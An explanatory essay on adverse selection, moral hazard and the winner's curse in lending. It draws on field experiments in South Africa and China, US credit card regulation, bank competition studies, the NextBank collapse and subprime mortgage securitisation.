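Karlan and Zinman separated the two by changing the interest rate after people had responded. They worked with a South African company that made small loans, mostly for four months, at a typical annual rate of about 200%. In 2003 the company sent 57,533 letters to former clients, each advertising a randomly chosen interest rate. The rates ran from 3.25% a month up to the client's normal rate, which for most was 11.75%.

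Altogether 5,028 people, or 8.7%, applied, and the company approved 4,348 of them. Loan officers decided whether to lend, and how much, without knowing the experimental rates. A computer then revealed the rate the borrower would pay, which for 41% of borrowers was lower than the rate in the letter.

Some invented default rates show how this separates the two effects.

| Rate in the letter | Rate charged | Default rate |
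|---|---|---|
| High | High | 15% |
| High | Low | 13% |
| Low | Low | 12% |

An ordinary trial would compare only the 15% with the 12%. Here, the gap between 15% and 13% is moral hazard, because both groups responded to the high-rate letter but were charged different rates. The gap between 13% and 12% is selection, because both groups were charged the low rate but responded to different letters.

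The method depends on the lower rate being a surprise. If clients had expected a discount, the rate in the letter wouldn't have been the one that attracted them. Karlan and Zinman found that the surprise rates were unrelated to who applied or whom the loan officers approved. No approved applicant turned down the loan, and only about 3% of those who got a lower rate changed how much they borrowed.

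The experiment also randomly selected 47% of clients to learn, after the paperwork was finished, that they would keep their low rate on any new loans for a year as long as they repaid on time. This third random element could not have affected who borrowed, because the clients had already taken their loans. It reduced default by between 13% and 21%, depending on the measure. For example, the share of loans that went to collection fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 12%. This is strong evidence of moral hazard, though it shows the effect of a reward for repaying more than the effect of a high rate. The effect of the current loan's rate was less certain, and reached even marginal statistical significance in only one of eight analyses.

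The evidence for selection was weaker. Higher rates in the letter were associated with more default in all eight analyses, but the effect was never statistically significant. Each extra percentage point on the advertised monthly rate raised the share of loans in collection by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.7. The results are therefore consistent with either no selection or a substantial amount.

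The choice of borrowers probably made adverse selection harder to detect. The main mailing went only to people who had borrowed from the company in the previous two years and had a good repayment record, so many people with hidden problems would already have dropped out of the group. First-time borrowers, whom a lender meets when it launches something new, defaulted at this company about twice as often as repeat borrowers. The company also sent offers at randomised interest rates to 3,000 strangers from a purchased list, and one borrowed. It then sent 5,000 letters without randomised rates to people on another list and got two responses.

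People may choose a loan partly based on how hard they expect to work to repay it, and this could offset selection on risk. Karlan and Zinman point out that their experiment measures only the net effect, so a result near zero could reflect two larger effects that offset each other. Phillips and Raffard describe an earlier version of the study that found strong evidence of adverse selection among women but not men, and of moral hazard among men but not women. That difference may be real, or it may result from splitting the sample.

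### A price cut at a Chinese online lender

A later experiment gives more precise numbers but can't separate the two effects. In early 2018 a large Chinese lending platform randomly chose 11,180 people it had already approved for a one-year loan and gave half of them a discount. The discount cut interest and fees from 36% of the amount borrowed to 21.5%. DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021) analysed the results in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*.

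About 58% of people accepted the loan at the standard price and 65% at the discounted price. The platform failed to collect roughly 13% of the payments owed at the standard price and 11% at the discounted price. Adding 10 points to the cost of the loan lowered take-up by about 4.3 points and raised these losses by about 1 point.

Arithmetic limits how much of this rise selection can explain. Out of every 100 people approved, about seven would borrow at the lower price but not at the higher one. Even if all seven would have repaid in full, losing them would raise the loss rate only from 11% to 12.3%. On these rounded figures, some of the rise to 13% must come from moral hazard or chance. A lender can use the same reasoning before it changes a price. If a tenth of its borrowers leave and nobody new arrives, their departure can raise the default rate by at most a ninth.

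The platform still did much better at the higher, standard price. For every 100 yuan lent, it got back about 118 yuan at the standard price and 108 at the discounted price. DeFusco and colleagues put its funding and running costs at about 14 yuan per 100 lent, which leaves a profit of roughly 4 yuan at the standard price and a loss of roughly 6 at the discounted one. The rise in unpaid debt cancelled only about a fifth of the extra income the standard price would otherwise have brought in.

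Repayment responded differently to price depending on people's credit ratings, which the average doesn't show. People with better and worse ratings were about equally likely to turn down a more expensive loan. But a 10-point rise in cost increased the loss rate by 1.2 to 1.3 points among those with worse ratings, and by only about half as much among those with the best rating, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. A lender looking only at take-up would miss this difference in repayment.

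DeFusco and colleagues used these estimates to calculate that competing lenders would charge about 30%, while a rate of about 9% would produce the greatest total benefit. The harm to society from hidden information is still small, at about $7 per applicant, because few people turn down a loan when the rate is too high.

### What happens when lenders can't raise rates later

Selection also affects who keeps a loan. US credit card lenders used to raise existing customers' rates when they learned something new about them. The CARD Act of 2009 restricted this. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, studied the effects using data from nearly all US card accounts and a large sample of credit reports.

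Before the law, about half of accounts that carried debt had an interest rate increase each year of the kind the law later restricted. Afterward, almost none did. Among accounts of the same age with similar starting credit scores, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile interest rates fell from about 7.5 percentage points to 5. Customers who became riskier after opening an account now paid much less for the added risk, and more of them seem to have kept borrowing.

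Lenders also raised the lowest rates, which had gone to the safest customers. Within credit-score groups, these rates rose relative to the average by more than 1 percentage point for most borrowers with good credit and by more than 2 points for subprime borrowers (FICO scores below 660). More people gave up borrowing in the groups where these rates rose most. Adverse selection predicts this pattern when lenders have to charge different people similar prices.

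To separate the law's effects from those of the recession and other changes, Nelson built a model of the market as it was before the Act and then imposed the restrictions on it. In the model, the new prices exceeded what over 30% of the safest subprime borrowers were willing to pay. The market did not collapse, though, and average rates fell, leaving consumers as a whole better off. Lenders had been charging large markups (more than 40% for a typical subprime customer), so they could take on riskier customers and still make money. Many customers also stayed when their rates changed because switching cards was a hassle. A lender with thin margins, or one whose customers can switch easily, would have less protection against adverse selection.

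### How large is the effect, and why does it vary?

The experiments used different loans and different measures of default, so any comparison is rough. In China, a 40% price cut reduced unpaid debt by about 2 percentage points, from 13%, through selection and moral hazard combined. For South African clients whose normal rate was 11.75% a month, the central estimate implies that advertising a rate 40% lower would reduce the share of loans in collection by 3.3 percentage points through selection alone. But the margin of error includes both zero and effects more than twice that size.

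Both effects are much smaller than the one in the steady-and-strained example, where the default rate rose 5.1 points when the interest rate rose 4. If the new pool responded as the Chinese borrowers did, raising the interest rate from 12% to 16% would increase its default rate from 9.8% to about 10.2%. The higher interest rate would still work, earning the lender about $22 per $1,000 instead of the $26 it hoped for. A $13 loss would require a much stronger reaction, which could happen if steady borrowers had a good alternative at 13%.

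The effect varies partly because lenders start with different default rates. Phillips and Raffard derive a formula in which a small price rise increases the default rate by z × D × (1 − D), where D is the current default rate and z is the share of repayers who leave minus the share of defaulters who leave. Suppose an extra percentage point of interest drives away 6% of the people who would repay and 1% of those who would default, so that z is 5%. A 2% default rate would then rise by about 0.1 percentage points, and a 20% default rate by 0.8 points. This fits the larger effect among Chinese borrowers with worse credit ratings, though moral hazard could produce the same pattern.

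It also matters when people learn the price. A letter reaches people who may have no plans to borrow, and most of them ignore it, as more than nine in ten did in South Africa. A small change in the offer could therefore make a large difference to who responded. The Chinese platform's customers had already applied, so most of them probably wanted the money. An extreme case is a trial that changed the contract on offer at a pawnshop branch from day to day. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports that 96.1% of the customers who answered a survey took a loan after they learned the terms, and that the number of loans and the amounts borrowed were the same under every contract. People who have already brought their jewellery to the shop are unlikely to leave over the details. If the shop had advertised its contracts in advance, different people might have come.

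How much a higher rate attracts riskier borrowers also depends on what the lender already knows about its customers. A good repayment record removes some of the hidden risk, so a lender that tests a new rate on former clients may find little adverse selection, then much more when it offers that rate to new borrowers.

Whether higher rates drive away safe borrowers also depends on whether other lenders offer them cheaper loans. DeFusco and colleagues report that Chinese banks were reluctant to lend to individuals, and that only about 15% of Chinese households had any debt other than a mortgage, compared with two thirds in the US. Many safe borrowers on the Chinese platform may therefore have had no cheaper offer, whereas an American with a good credit record who gets an expensive offer in the post may also have a cheaper one.

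## How do other lenders' decisions change who applies?

A lender's applicants include people whom other lenders have turned down. These people are riskier than first-time applicants with the same records, because the other lenders refused some of them for good reason. Borrowers who choose a lender because its rivals offered them worse terms also carry extra risk. Economists call this problem the winner's curse, a term that comes from auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the highest bid tends to come from the company that most overestimated how much oil is there.

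### The second lender's applicants

Suppose 10% of applicants are bad, meaning they will default, and the rest are good. A lender's test passes 80% of good applicants and 30% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 first-time applicants, 720 good and 30 bad applicants pass, so 4% of the people the lender approves are bad. On the loan terms in the break-even example, the lender earns about $31 per $1,000 lent.

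The test rejects the other 250 applicants, of whom 70 are bad. All 250 then apply to a second lender, which uses an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. It passes 144 of the 180 good applicants and 21 of the 70 bad ones. Now 12.7% of the people who pass are bad, and the second lender loses about $32 per $1,000.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds. The odds that an applicant is bad start at 1 to 9. A bad applicant is 3.5 times as likely as a good one to fail a test (70% against 20%), so a refusal multiplies the odds by 3.5. A bad applicant is 0.375 times as likely to pass (30% against 80%), so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.375. One refusal and one pass make the odds 1/9 × 3.5 × 0.375 = 0.146, which is a 12.7% chance. A second lender that doesn't know about the refusal leaves out the 3.5 and estimates a 4% chance.

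*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) models people who apply to one bank after another until one accepts them or all have refused. With the tests above, the outcome depends on the number of lenders as follows.

| Lenders | Good applicants who get a loan | Bad applicants who get a loan | Bad share of borrowers | Profit per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 4.0% | $31 |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 5.6% | $20 |
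| 3 | 99% | 66% | 6.9% | $11 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 8.5% | −$1 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 9.7% | −$10 |

Good applicants soon find a loan, while bad ones get another 30% chance of approval at every lender they try. With five lenders, lending loses money, even though each lender's test is as accurate as it was when a single lender earned $31. Real applicants give up sooner than this example assumes. Shaffer points out that applying takes time and money and that repeated refusals are discouraging, so each additional lender should matter less than the one before.

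An established lender's records already include borrowers whom rivals refused, so a model fitted to those records accounts for them. The model's forecast goes wrong when the share of these borrowers changes, which can happen when a rival changes its screening. Suppose one of two lenders improves its test so that it passes 90% of good applicants and only 10% of bad ones. Half the people it refuses are now bad applicants, and the bad share of the other lender's borrowers rises from 5.6% to 6.7%, even though that lender has changed nothing. Hachem (2020) argues in *Inefficiently Low Screening with Walrasian Markets* that well-informed lenders are too selective from society's point of view, because they ignore the worse pool of applicants they leave for everyone else.

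### When applicants have several offers

People can also apply to several lenders at once. Suppose all 1,000 apply to two lenders with the original tests, and anyone approved by both picks one at random. Each lender approves 750 people, of whom 4% are bad. But 80% of the good people it approves also have an offer from the other lender, compared with 30% of the bad ones. It keeps 60% of the good people and 85% of the bad ones, so 5.6% of its borrowers are bad.

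That is the same figure as for two lenders in the table, because in both cases everyone who can pass at least one test gets a loan. Here, though, nobody has a past refusal for the lender to find, and the lender can observe only a take-up of 61%. Coots and colleagues suspected something similar at the online lender they audited, where safer applicants seemed to leave for better terms.

Lenders that set prices by risk can also end up with worse borrowers than their models predict. Suppose both lenders now offer everyone a loan, at a low rate to people who pass and a high rate to people who fail. Each applicant takes the cheaper offer and picks at random if the two are equal. Across all applicants, each lender's model is perfectly calibrated. It predicts that 4% of those who pass and 28% of those who fail are bad, and those are the true rates. Among the people who borrow from that lender, the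 rates are 5.6% and 57.6%. The high-rate group is much worse than predicted because anyone who failed this lender's test but passed the other's took the other lender's low-rate loan.

In this example, a lender wins 85% of the bad applicants it mistook for good ones, but only 10% of the good applicants it mistook for bad ones. Its errors don't cancel out, because borrowers accept offers that are too cheap and decline those that are too expensive. A careful bidder at an auction allows for this by bidding less than its estimate of the prize's value. A lender can likewise charge more than the rate it calculates from its model, though the right amount depends on how many rivals are quoting and how good their models are.

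Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht (2015), in *The Winner's Curse*, apply the auction idea to whole banks. In this view, overoptimistic banks win too much business and later write off unusually large amounts. This fits their German data, in which banks whose lending had grown excessively later had disproportionate write-offs. Fast growth can also come from deliberately loose standards, so the pattern doesn't prove that the banks misjudged risk.

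### Broecker's model of price competition

Broecker (1990) gives the best-known formal treatment in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*. In the model, banks with imperfect, independent tests announce the interest rates at which they will lend to people who pass. As in the table, when there are more banks, more people pass at least one test, so the average borrower is less creditworthy. Broecker shows that when all banks charge the same rate, each has a reason to undercut the others, because a lower rate gives it a more creditworthy pool of borrowers.

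When two lenders charge the same rate, 5.6% of their borrowers are bad, and both break even at a rate of about 9.9%. If one cuts its rate to 9.8%, everyone applies there first. Only 4% of its borrowers are now bad, and it earns about $10 per $1,000 on a larger number of loans. The other lender gets the applicants the first one refused. Undercutting normally brings a seller more customers at a thinner margin, but here it also brings better customers. Good and bad borrowers are equally keen on a low rate in this example, so the difference in borrower quality comes entirely from the lenders' tests.

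The two lenders' rates can't settle. At 8.75% the cheaper lender only breaks even, and its rival does better by charging more than 15.6% to the people the cheaper lender refuses. But then the cheaper lender can raise its own rate to just below its rival's and still get the first pick of applicants, and the undercutting starts again. Morrison and Vulkan (2004), in *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening*, note that Broecker proved no set of fixed rates is stable. They find a stable outcome, with every bank charging the same rate, if banks choose how thoroughly to screen and each improvement in screening costs more than the last.

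### Evidence from loan losses

A lender entering a market suffers most from the winner's curse, because its applicants include a backlog of people whom every existing lender has refused. *Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets* (Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner, 2026) quotes the chief financial officer of a new bank, who told Shaffer that "every deadbeat in town lines up to try to borrow from you".

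Suppose a third lender opens in a town with two, and its test is as accurate as theirs. If it gets a third of the year's applicants plus everyone both older lenders refused the year before, 10.1% of its borrowers will be bad, compared with 6.9% at the older lenders. On the usual terms, the older lenders will still make money, but the new one will lose about $13 per $1,000.

Shaffer looked for this pattern in the records of all US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995. After recoveries, new banks wrote off 60% less of their lending than average in their first year, presumably because new loans take time to go bad. From the third year to the sixth, they wrote off roughly twice as much of their lending as mature banks. The gap then narrowed and was no longer statistically significant by the tenth year.

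Inexperience could produce the same pattern. Shaffer thinks this is unlikely because regulators require a new bank to have experienced people in key positions. But experienced bankers may still know little about a new town, and the data don't show which borrowers other banks had refused. A bank's age explained less than 1% of the variation in losses across banks.

Shaffer then compared nearly 3,000 mature banks in more than 300 US metropolitan areas in 1990. Losses were higher in areas with more banks, and each additional bank mattered less than the one before, as the model predicts. Going from five banks to six raised the share of lending written off by an estimated 0.027 percentage points, compared with an average of about 1%. Going from five to 50 would add an estimated 0.34 points, so the difference between cities with few banks and those with many is large even though one new competitor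 has a modest effect. The effect was significant for commercial loans and for total lending, but not for consumer loans.

Beyhaghi and colleagues have better data on what banks believe about borrowers. Large US banks must report to the Federal Reserve how likely they think each corporate loan over $1 million is to default. In counties with about six more banks, interest rates were 0.07 percentage points higher, compared with an average margin of about 1.5 points. Banks there also estimated higher default risk, even among firms that looked alike on paper, and lent more in total. More competition normally lowers interest rates, so together these results suggest that additional banks let riskier firms find a loan.

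Counties with many banks may differ in other ways, so Beyhaghi and colleagues also used a change in regulation. In 2016, new capital requirements led the largest banks to lend less. A firm without a loan from one of these banks was then less likely to be a bad risk, since the bank might simply have been cutting back. Interest rates and estimated default risk then fell in counties where the largest banks had been most active, whereas an ordinary loss of competition would have raised rates.

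Evidence from consumer lending suggests a somewhat different mechanism. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* summarises a study of car loans by Yannelis and Zhang. In their model, a lender pays a fixed cost for technology that screens out likely defaulters. A lender that shares the market with many rivals has fewer customers to spread that cost over, so it has less reason to pay it. More competition can therefore lead to weaker screening, riskier borrowers and higher interest rates. In the car loan data, more competition was associated with higher rates in markets with many high-risk borrowers. In low-risk markets, the model predicts that competition lowers rates, as it usually does.

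The winner's curse can weaken screening. In the model in *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness*, when more banks compete, winning a borrower is a worse sign of the borrower's quality, so each bank screens less often. Loan rates can then rise if screening is cheap, but they fall if it is expensive. A lender whose defaults rise after a competitor arrives may therefore be lending to applicants the competitor rejected, or it may be screening less itself.

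### When lenders make the same mistakes

Shaffer suggested that consumer loans showed no clear effect because consumer lenders use the same credit bureau data and often the same scores. Beyhaghi and colleagues make a similar point about small business owners, who have personal credit scores that any bank can buy. Corporations have no equivalent score, so each bank has to form its own opinion of them.

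If lenders' tests are identical, each lender refuses everyone the others refused, so the share of borrowers who are bad stays at 4% no matter how many lenders there are. Shaffer calculated that twenty banks with independent tests, each right 90% of the time, would between them lend to 88% of bad applicants, and that a single shared test right only 53% of the time would give the same loss rate.

The coin-toss test would also refuse nearly half of the good applicants, so profit is a better basis for comparison. In one of Shaffer's examples, 20% of applicants were bad and repaid half of what they owed. A shared test with 53.5% accuracy was as profitable as the independent tests with 90% accuracy. In another example, 10% were bad and repaid 80%, and the shared test needed 89.7% accuracy to match the independent ones. Sharing a test is therefore most attractive when there are many bad borrowers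 and they repay little, as in a recession.

Real tests share some errors but not others, and the second lender's results depend heavily on which ones they share. The 250 people whom the first lender refused include 180 good applicants and 70 bad ones. If both tests reject the same good applicants, perhaps because both penalize irregular income, but their errors on bad applicants are independent, the second lender approves none of the 180 good applicants and 21 of the bad ones, so all its approvals are bad. If both tests instead wrongly approve the same bad applicants, but their errors on good applicants are independent, the second lender rejects all 70 bad applicants and approves 144 good ones, so none of its approvals are bad.

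In both cases, each test still passes 80% of good first-time applicants and 30% of bad ones. So the bad share among the second lender's approvals could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and neither lender could work it out from its own accuracy figures.

### A market divided by shared errors

*Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) models an entire credit market in which lenders' errors overlap. An earlier draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (2025), explains how the model works. Every borrower is either good and repays in full, or bad and defaults. Borrowers also differ in opacity, which measures how hard they are to judge on a scale from 0 to 1. An opaque good borrower might have messy paperwork, while an opaque bad one might have paperwork that looks immaculate.

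Lenders start out identical and can pay for more precise screening. A lender with precision α judges a good borrower correctly if the borrower's opacity is below β + α(1 − β), and a bad one correctly if it is below (1 − β) + αβ. The number β sets the balance between the two kinds of error. If β is 0.5, both limits are 0.5 + 0.5α, so a lender with precision 0.4 judges everyone with opacity below 0.7 correctly and everyone above it wrongly. For a lender with precision 0.8, the limit is 0.9. The less precise lender therefore misjudges every borrower the more precise one misjudges.

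Borrowers apply at the lowest interest rate first and move to higher ones only if refused. The market then splits into three parts.

Lenders with fairly basic screening charge a single low rate. They accept good borrowers who are easy to recognise, along with the bad ones whose paperwork looks best. Lenders with more precise screening charge higher rates to good borrowers whom the low-rate lenders wrongly refused. They make no bad loans, because the bad borrowers who could have fooled them have already taken the cheaper loans. Lenders that don't screen charge a very high rate. They get the good borrowers who are hardest to recognise, mixed with bad borrowers whom all the other lenders have identified as bad.

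Lenders that screen precisely therefore benefit from their rivals' mistakes, the reverse of the usual winner's curse. Lenders that don't screen applicants bear the full winner's curse and charge borrowers for it.

In the draft's comparison case, each lender keeps the same error rates, but the errors are independent. With β at 0.5 and opacity spread evenly, a lender with precision 0.4 still misjudges 30% of borrowers, but a different 30% from its rivals. The three-part division disappears. Interest rates rise smoothly, and the most precise lenders charge the most.

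Nordqvist (2026), in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*, also reports from the October 2026 version that shared errors can lower the rate at a given level of screening skill while the average borrower pays more, because more of the lending takes place at high rates. As an invented example, suppose independent errors put 80% of borrowers at 10% interest and 20% at 20%, for an average of 12%. If shared errors put 60% at 9% and 40% at 19%, both rates are lower, but the average is 13%.

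A lender's decisions can also affect borrowers it never serves. The draft considers "open banking", in which customers can have one bank share their data with others. If this brings in new lenders with only basic screening, they take on many of the opaque bad borrowers, which improves the pool left for lenders that don't screen. If it brings in lenders with intermediate skill, they take more of the good borrowers, and the borrowers left paying the highest rates pay even more.

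These results depend on strong assumptions. Borrowers in the main version don't know whether they are good or bad, so private knowledge doesn't affect where they apply. They can apply to any number of lenders at no cost, and they always start with the cheapest. The less precise lender also makes every mistake the more precise lender makes, which wouldn't be true of two lenders with equally precise models but different data. Everyone eventually gets a loan in the basic version, according to Nordqvist, so it describes expensive credit better than outright exclusion.

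The model doesn't estimate how much real lenders' errors overlap, or show that any lender's software has raised anyone's interest rate. Nordqvist adds that buying models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee different errors, since the models may use the same information. To measure the overlap directly, researchers would need to know how people refused by one lender repaid a different one, and a single lender's records seldom contain both the refusal and the repayment.

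## What happened when lenders relied on models for new kinds of borrowers?

Weak management, fraud, a worsening economy and adverse selection can all contribute when a new kind of lending fails, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one of them. An internet credit card bank that collapsed in 2002 had most of these problems. Subprime mortgages failed on a far larger scale a few years later, but researchers could analyze the records of individual loans.

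### NextBank's internet credit cards

In December 1997 NextCard, a company in San Francisco, launched a Visa card available only through its website. The company's software fetched each applicant's credit reports, scored them and usually gave an answer in under 30 seconds. An outside bank funded the cards at first. In May 1999 NextCard won preliminary approval to run its own bank, NextBank.

The OCC granted the request in *Conditional Approval #312* (1999) and thought it reasonable to expect profits in line with the bank's projections. The software combined FICO scorecards with the company's own lending rules, which the OCC called conservative. Most of the managers had worked together at Providian, another credit card bank. The company recorded which website each customer came from, studied how those customers behaved, and adjusted its advertising accordingly.

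It did note that the loans were "unseasoned", meaning too new to show how well people would repay. After 15 months NextCard had 40,000 active accounts owing $125 million. Partly for this reason, the OCC made the bank hold extra capital for its first three years. Nobody had long experience of lending to people who had clicked on a credit card advertisement, and the scorecards drew instead on long experience of borrowers in general.

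NextCard then grew fast. American Banker's *NextCard Results Dazzle — as Do Its Projections* reports that by the third quarter of 2000 it had 577,000 accounts, up 331% in a year, and was placing about three billion banner ads, button ads and emails a month. It had tested 200,000 banner ads that year and could quickly drop a campaign that wasn't working. But it takes months to learn whether borrowers repay, while a company can see within hours whether people click and apply. The chief executive, John Hashman, said NextCard could have become profitable sooner by growing more slowly, but that this was the time to invest.

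The OCC closed NextBank on 7 February 2002. The OCC (2002) said that the bank's assets had lower credit quality than its business plan had projected, and that the bank had failed to identify the extent of the problem. Credit losses and high operating expenses had used up the $300 million of capital that NextCard had put into the bank.

### How growth and accounting hid the losses

A charge-off is a debt that a lender writes off as uncollectable, and the charge-off rate is usually the year's charge-offs divided by the loans outstanding. This rate makes a fast-growing lender's loans look safer than they are, because new loans add to the total before any of them have had time to go bad. Suppose a lender writes off $65 million a year and its loans grow from $1 billion to $1.5 billion in six months. Its charge-off rate is 4.3% of its current loans, but 6.5% of the loans it had six months earlier,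 which are the ones now failing.

NextCard's managers watched both kinds of figure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, later sued five of them. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Legal and Equitable Relief*, Hashman wrote in November 2000 that the loss rate with a six-month lag was around 6.5% and needed to come down to 5.5%. The complaint alleges that the company lowered its published figures by moving seriously overdue loans into a category called "held for sale", and that it reported a charge-off rate of 3.10% for the last quarter of 2000 when its own books showed 4.46%. Hashman called this "accounting gimmickry" in handwritten notes. The executives settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

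In 2001 the company also began to label more of its losses as fraud. It first included $1.4 million of accounts on which the cardholder had never made a payment, and then $2.3 million of accounts whose holders had filed for bankruptcy in circumstances that a collections firm thought it could challenge. The OCC rejected both changes. Under its rules, the charge-off rate for the third quarter of 2001 was 7.89%. Under the company's method, the rate would have been 6.13%, in line with what the company had told investors to expect.

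The labels affected the bank's survival as well as its reputation. NextBank had sold much of its card debt to a trust, whose investors were supposed to take on the risk. When it classed an overdue account in the trust as fraud, it bought the account back at full value. The OCC concluded that the bank was still bearing losses it claimed to have passed on, so the bank had to hold capital against those loans too. American Banker's *NextCard — Pressed by FDIC, OCC — Up for Sale* reports that this added about $537.5 million to the assets the bank had to hold capital against, bringing them to $2.1 billion. The regulators classed the bank as "significantly undercapitalized", and nobody would buy it.

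### Was it fraud, bad management or adverse selection?

NextCard blamed fraud for its losses, saying that criminals had used stolen identities to open accounts. Hashman attributed most of an $11 million operating loss in the second quarter of 2001 to this fraud. An analyst quoted by American Banker agreed that instant approval had made the company an easy target. Some of the losses were surely fraud, but the disputed accounts made up only about 22% of third-quarter charge-offs (the gap between 6.13% and 7.89%). Even if all of them had been fraudulent, the remaining charge-off rate of 6.13% would still have been well above the 4.46% on the company's books three quarters earlier, although part of that rise came from loans getting older as growth slowed.

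The disputed accounts are also ambiguous, because someone who never makes a payment may be a thief using a stolen name, or a real person who was already broke and took the card because no one else would lend to them. The second would be an extreme case of adverse selection. The bankruptcies look less like identity theft, since a thief has little reason to file for bankruptcy in the victim's name.

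Government reviewers mostly blamed management. The Treasury's inspector general had to review the failure because it cost the deposit insurance fund so much. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Division of Resolutions and Receiverships' Resolution and Management of Credit Card Portfolios* (2003), that review's main conclusion was that NextBank had grown rapidly without managing the growth properly, which led to unacceptable credit risk, losses and operational problems. The Treasury OIG's *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (2004), which compares seven failed institutions, lists NextBank's faults as deficient management, poor assets and weak accounting. It doesn't list fraud, but the frauds it discusses were committed by insiders, so the omission is little evidence about whether customers were dishonest. It also predates the SEC's lawsuit by four months.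 By then the estimated cost to the insurance fund was $259 million.

FDIC staff who handled the closure came closer to blaming the scoring. They wrote in the Asset Securitization Report's *NextBank Failure* (2002) that the bank had relied too optimistically on factors that "either masked or failed to predict the inherent dangers" in its loans, but they did not name the factors. They also noted that, almost from the start, NextBank had spent more on servicing the accounts than it earned in servicing fees.

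Costs like these must have mattered a great deal, because unexpected defaults alone would have taken years to use up $300 million. NextCard's card loans had reached about $2 billion by late 2001, and a charge-off rate three points above plan on that amount would cost $60 million a year. The company had been much smaller for most of its history, so the same rate would have cost it less in earlier years.

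The 2001 recession made the bank's problems worse but can't have started them. By October 2000 the OCC had already pressed the bank's board into adopting a plan to correct them, and managers were discussing excessive losses that November, several months before the recession began.

Adverse selection probably played a part. Nearly every other card company found customers by post, which let it pick people with suitable credit records before inviting them to apply. Ausubel's experiments showed that the people who reply to such letters are self-selected too, but they come from a list the lender has chosen. NextCard operated without that first filter. According to the SEC's complaint, anyone with internet access could apply, even someone in financial difficulty. The company also targeted "revolvers", people who carry card debt from month to month, and based its offers partly on how much debt an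 applicant wanted to transfer from other cards. Such offers appeal most to people with large debts they can't clear.

However, much of the extra risk may have been visible. According to the SEC's *Jeremy R. Lent, John V. Hashman, Yinzi Cai, Douglas Wachtel* (2004), a summary of the lawsuit, the internet business model led NextCard to issue cards to many people with "relatively poor credit". If their credit reports showed this, NextCard could see the risk it was accepting. According to the complaint, NextCard only "supposedly" rejected people whose FICO scores averaged below 680. In October 2001 regulators barred it from opening accounts for anyone under 680, which would have had little point if it had always rejected those people.

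The OCC found that NextCard's borrowers were worse than the bank had expected in its business plan. The plan could have been wrong because of risk the scores missed, a loosely enforced cut-off or optimism. To measure the risk the scores missed, someone would have to compare NextCard's customers with other lenders' customers who had the same scores, over the same months.

### Why a lender might stop checking

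Subprime mortgages, which went to people with damaged credit records, offer a better test. Lenders securitised many of these loans, meaning they sold them into large pools, and investors bought the right to the borrowers' repayments. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors and rating agencies used default models to judge the pools, and the models then failed badly. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

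Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that securitisation itself helped cause the models to fail. Hard information about a borrower, such as a credit score, is easy to record and pass on. Soft information is anything a third party can't verify, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant's job is at risk, or a suspicion that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Soft information takes time and money to collect, but investors won't pay more for a loan because of information they can't verify.

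In an example with invented numbers, a lender has many applicants with the same hard information, and 4% of them are sure to default. Each default costs the loan's owner $600. The lender can check applicants for $10 each to identify those who will default and refuse them. If it keeps all its loans, checking saves an average of $24 per applicant, well above the $10 cost. Now suppose it sells some of its loans, chosen at random, at a price that depends only on hard information.

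| Share of loans sold | Lender's saving from checking one applicant | Cost of checking | Does the lender check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $24.00 | $10 | Yes |
| 35% | $15.60 | $10 | Yes |
| 70% | $7.20 | $10 | No |

The lender stops checking when it sells more than 58% of its loans. If the other 96% of applicants have a 5% chance of default, the default rate on its loans then jumps from 5% to 8.8%, while their credit scores stay exactly as they were. (The example leaves out any profit on selling a loan. Including it would make the lender even keener to approve people it knew were bad.)

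The study's formal model has three types of borrower, whose hard information is strong, middling or weak. The lender pays for soft information only about the middling group, because the other two are clear enough without it. Rajan and colleagues prove that lenders can be relied on to collect soft information only if they sell a low enough share of their loans, and that above some higher share they may collect none.

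The journal version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) shifts the emphasis from the information lenders collect to the information they report. A lender may know that a loan is poor but make it anyway because it looks good on every measure that investors see.

This is adverse selection with the investor in the position of the uninformed lender. The investor offers to buy loans at a price based on their recorded characteristics, and the offer attracts loans that are worse than they look. This can happen even if the applicants haven't changed and know nothing that the lender doesn't. In the formal model, investors understand this and pay less for the loans. Anyone who relied on a default model fitted to older loans would have paid too much.

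### Testing an old model on new mortgages

Rajan and colleagues had records covering more than 90% of securitised subprime loans. They report results for people buying homes to live in, and they counted defaults that occurred within 24 months. They treated 1997 to 2000 as a period of low securitisation, when lenders sold an average of about 35% of subprime loans, and 2001 onward as a period of high securitisation, when lenders sold an average of about 70%.

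The researchers first looked for signs that lenders had stopped using soft information, such as what a loan officer learns in an interview. When loan officers act on such information, two borrowers with the same credit score will often pay different rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan amount divided by the home's value) explained only about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but almost 50% by 2006. Rates for people with the same score also moved closer together, especially for those with low scores, about whom lenders have the most to learn from an interview.

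The 2015 version reports that interest rates became worse over the period at predicting who would default. If credit scores had simply become more accurate, giving lenders good reason to rely on them, interest rates should have become better at predicting default.

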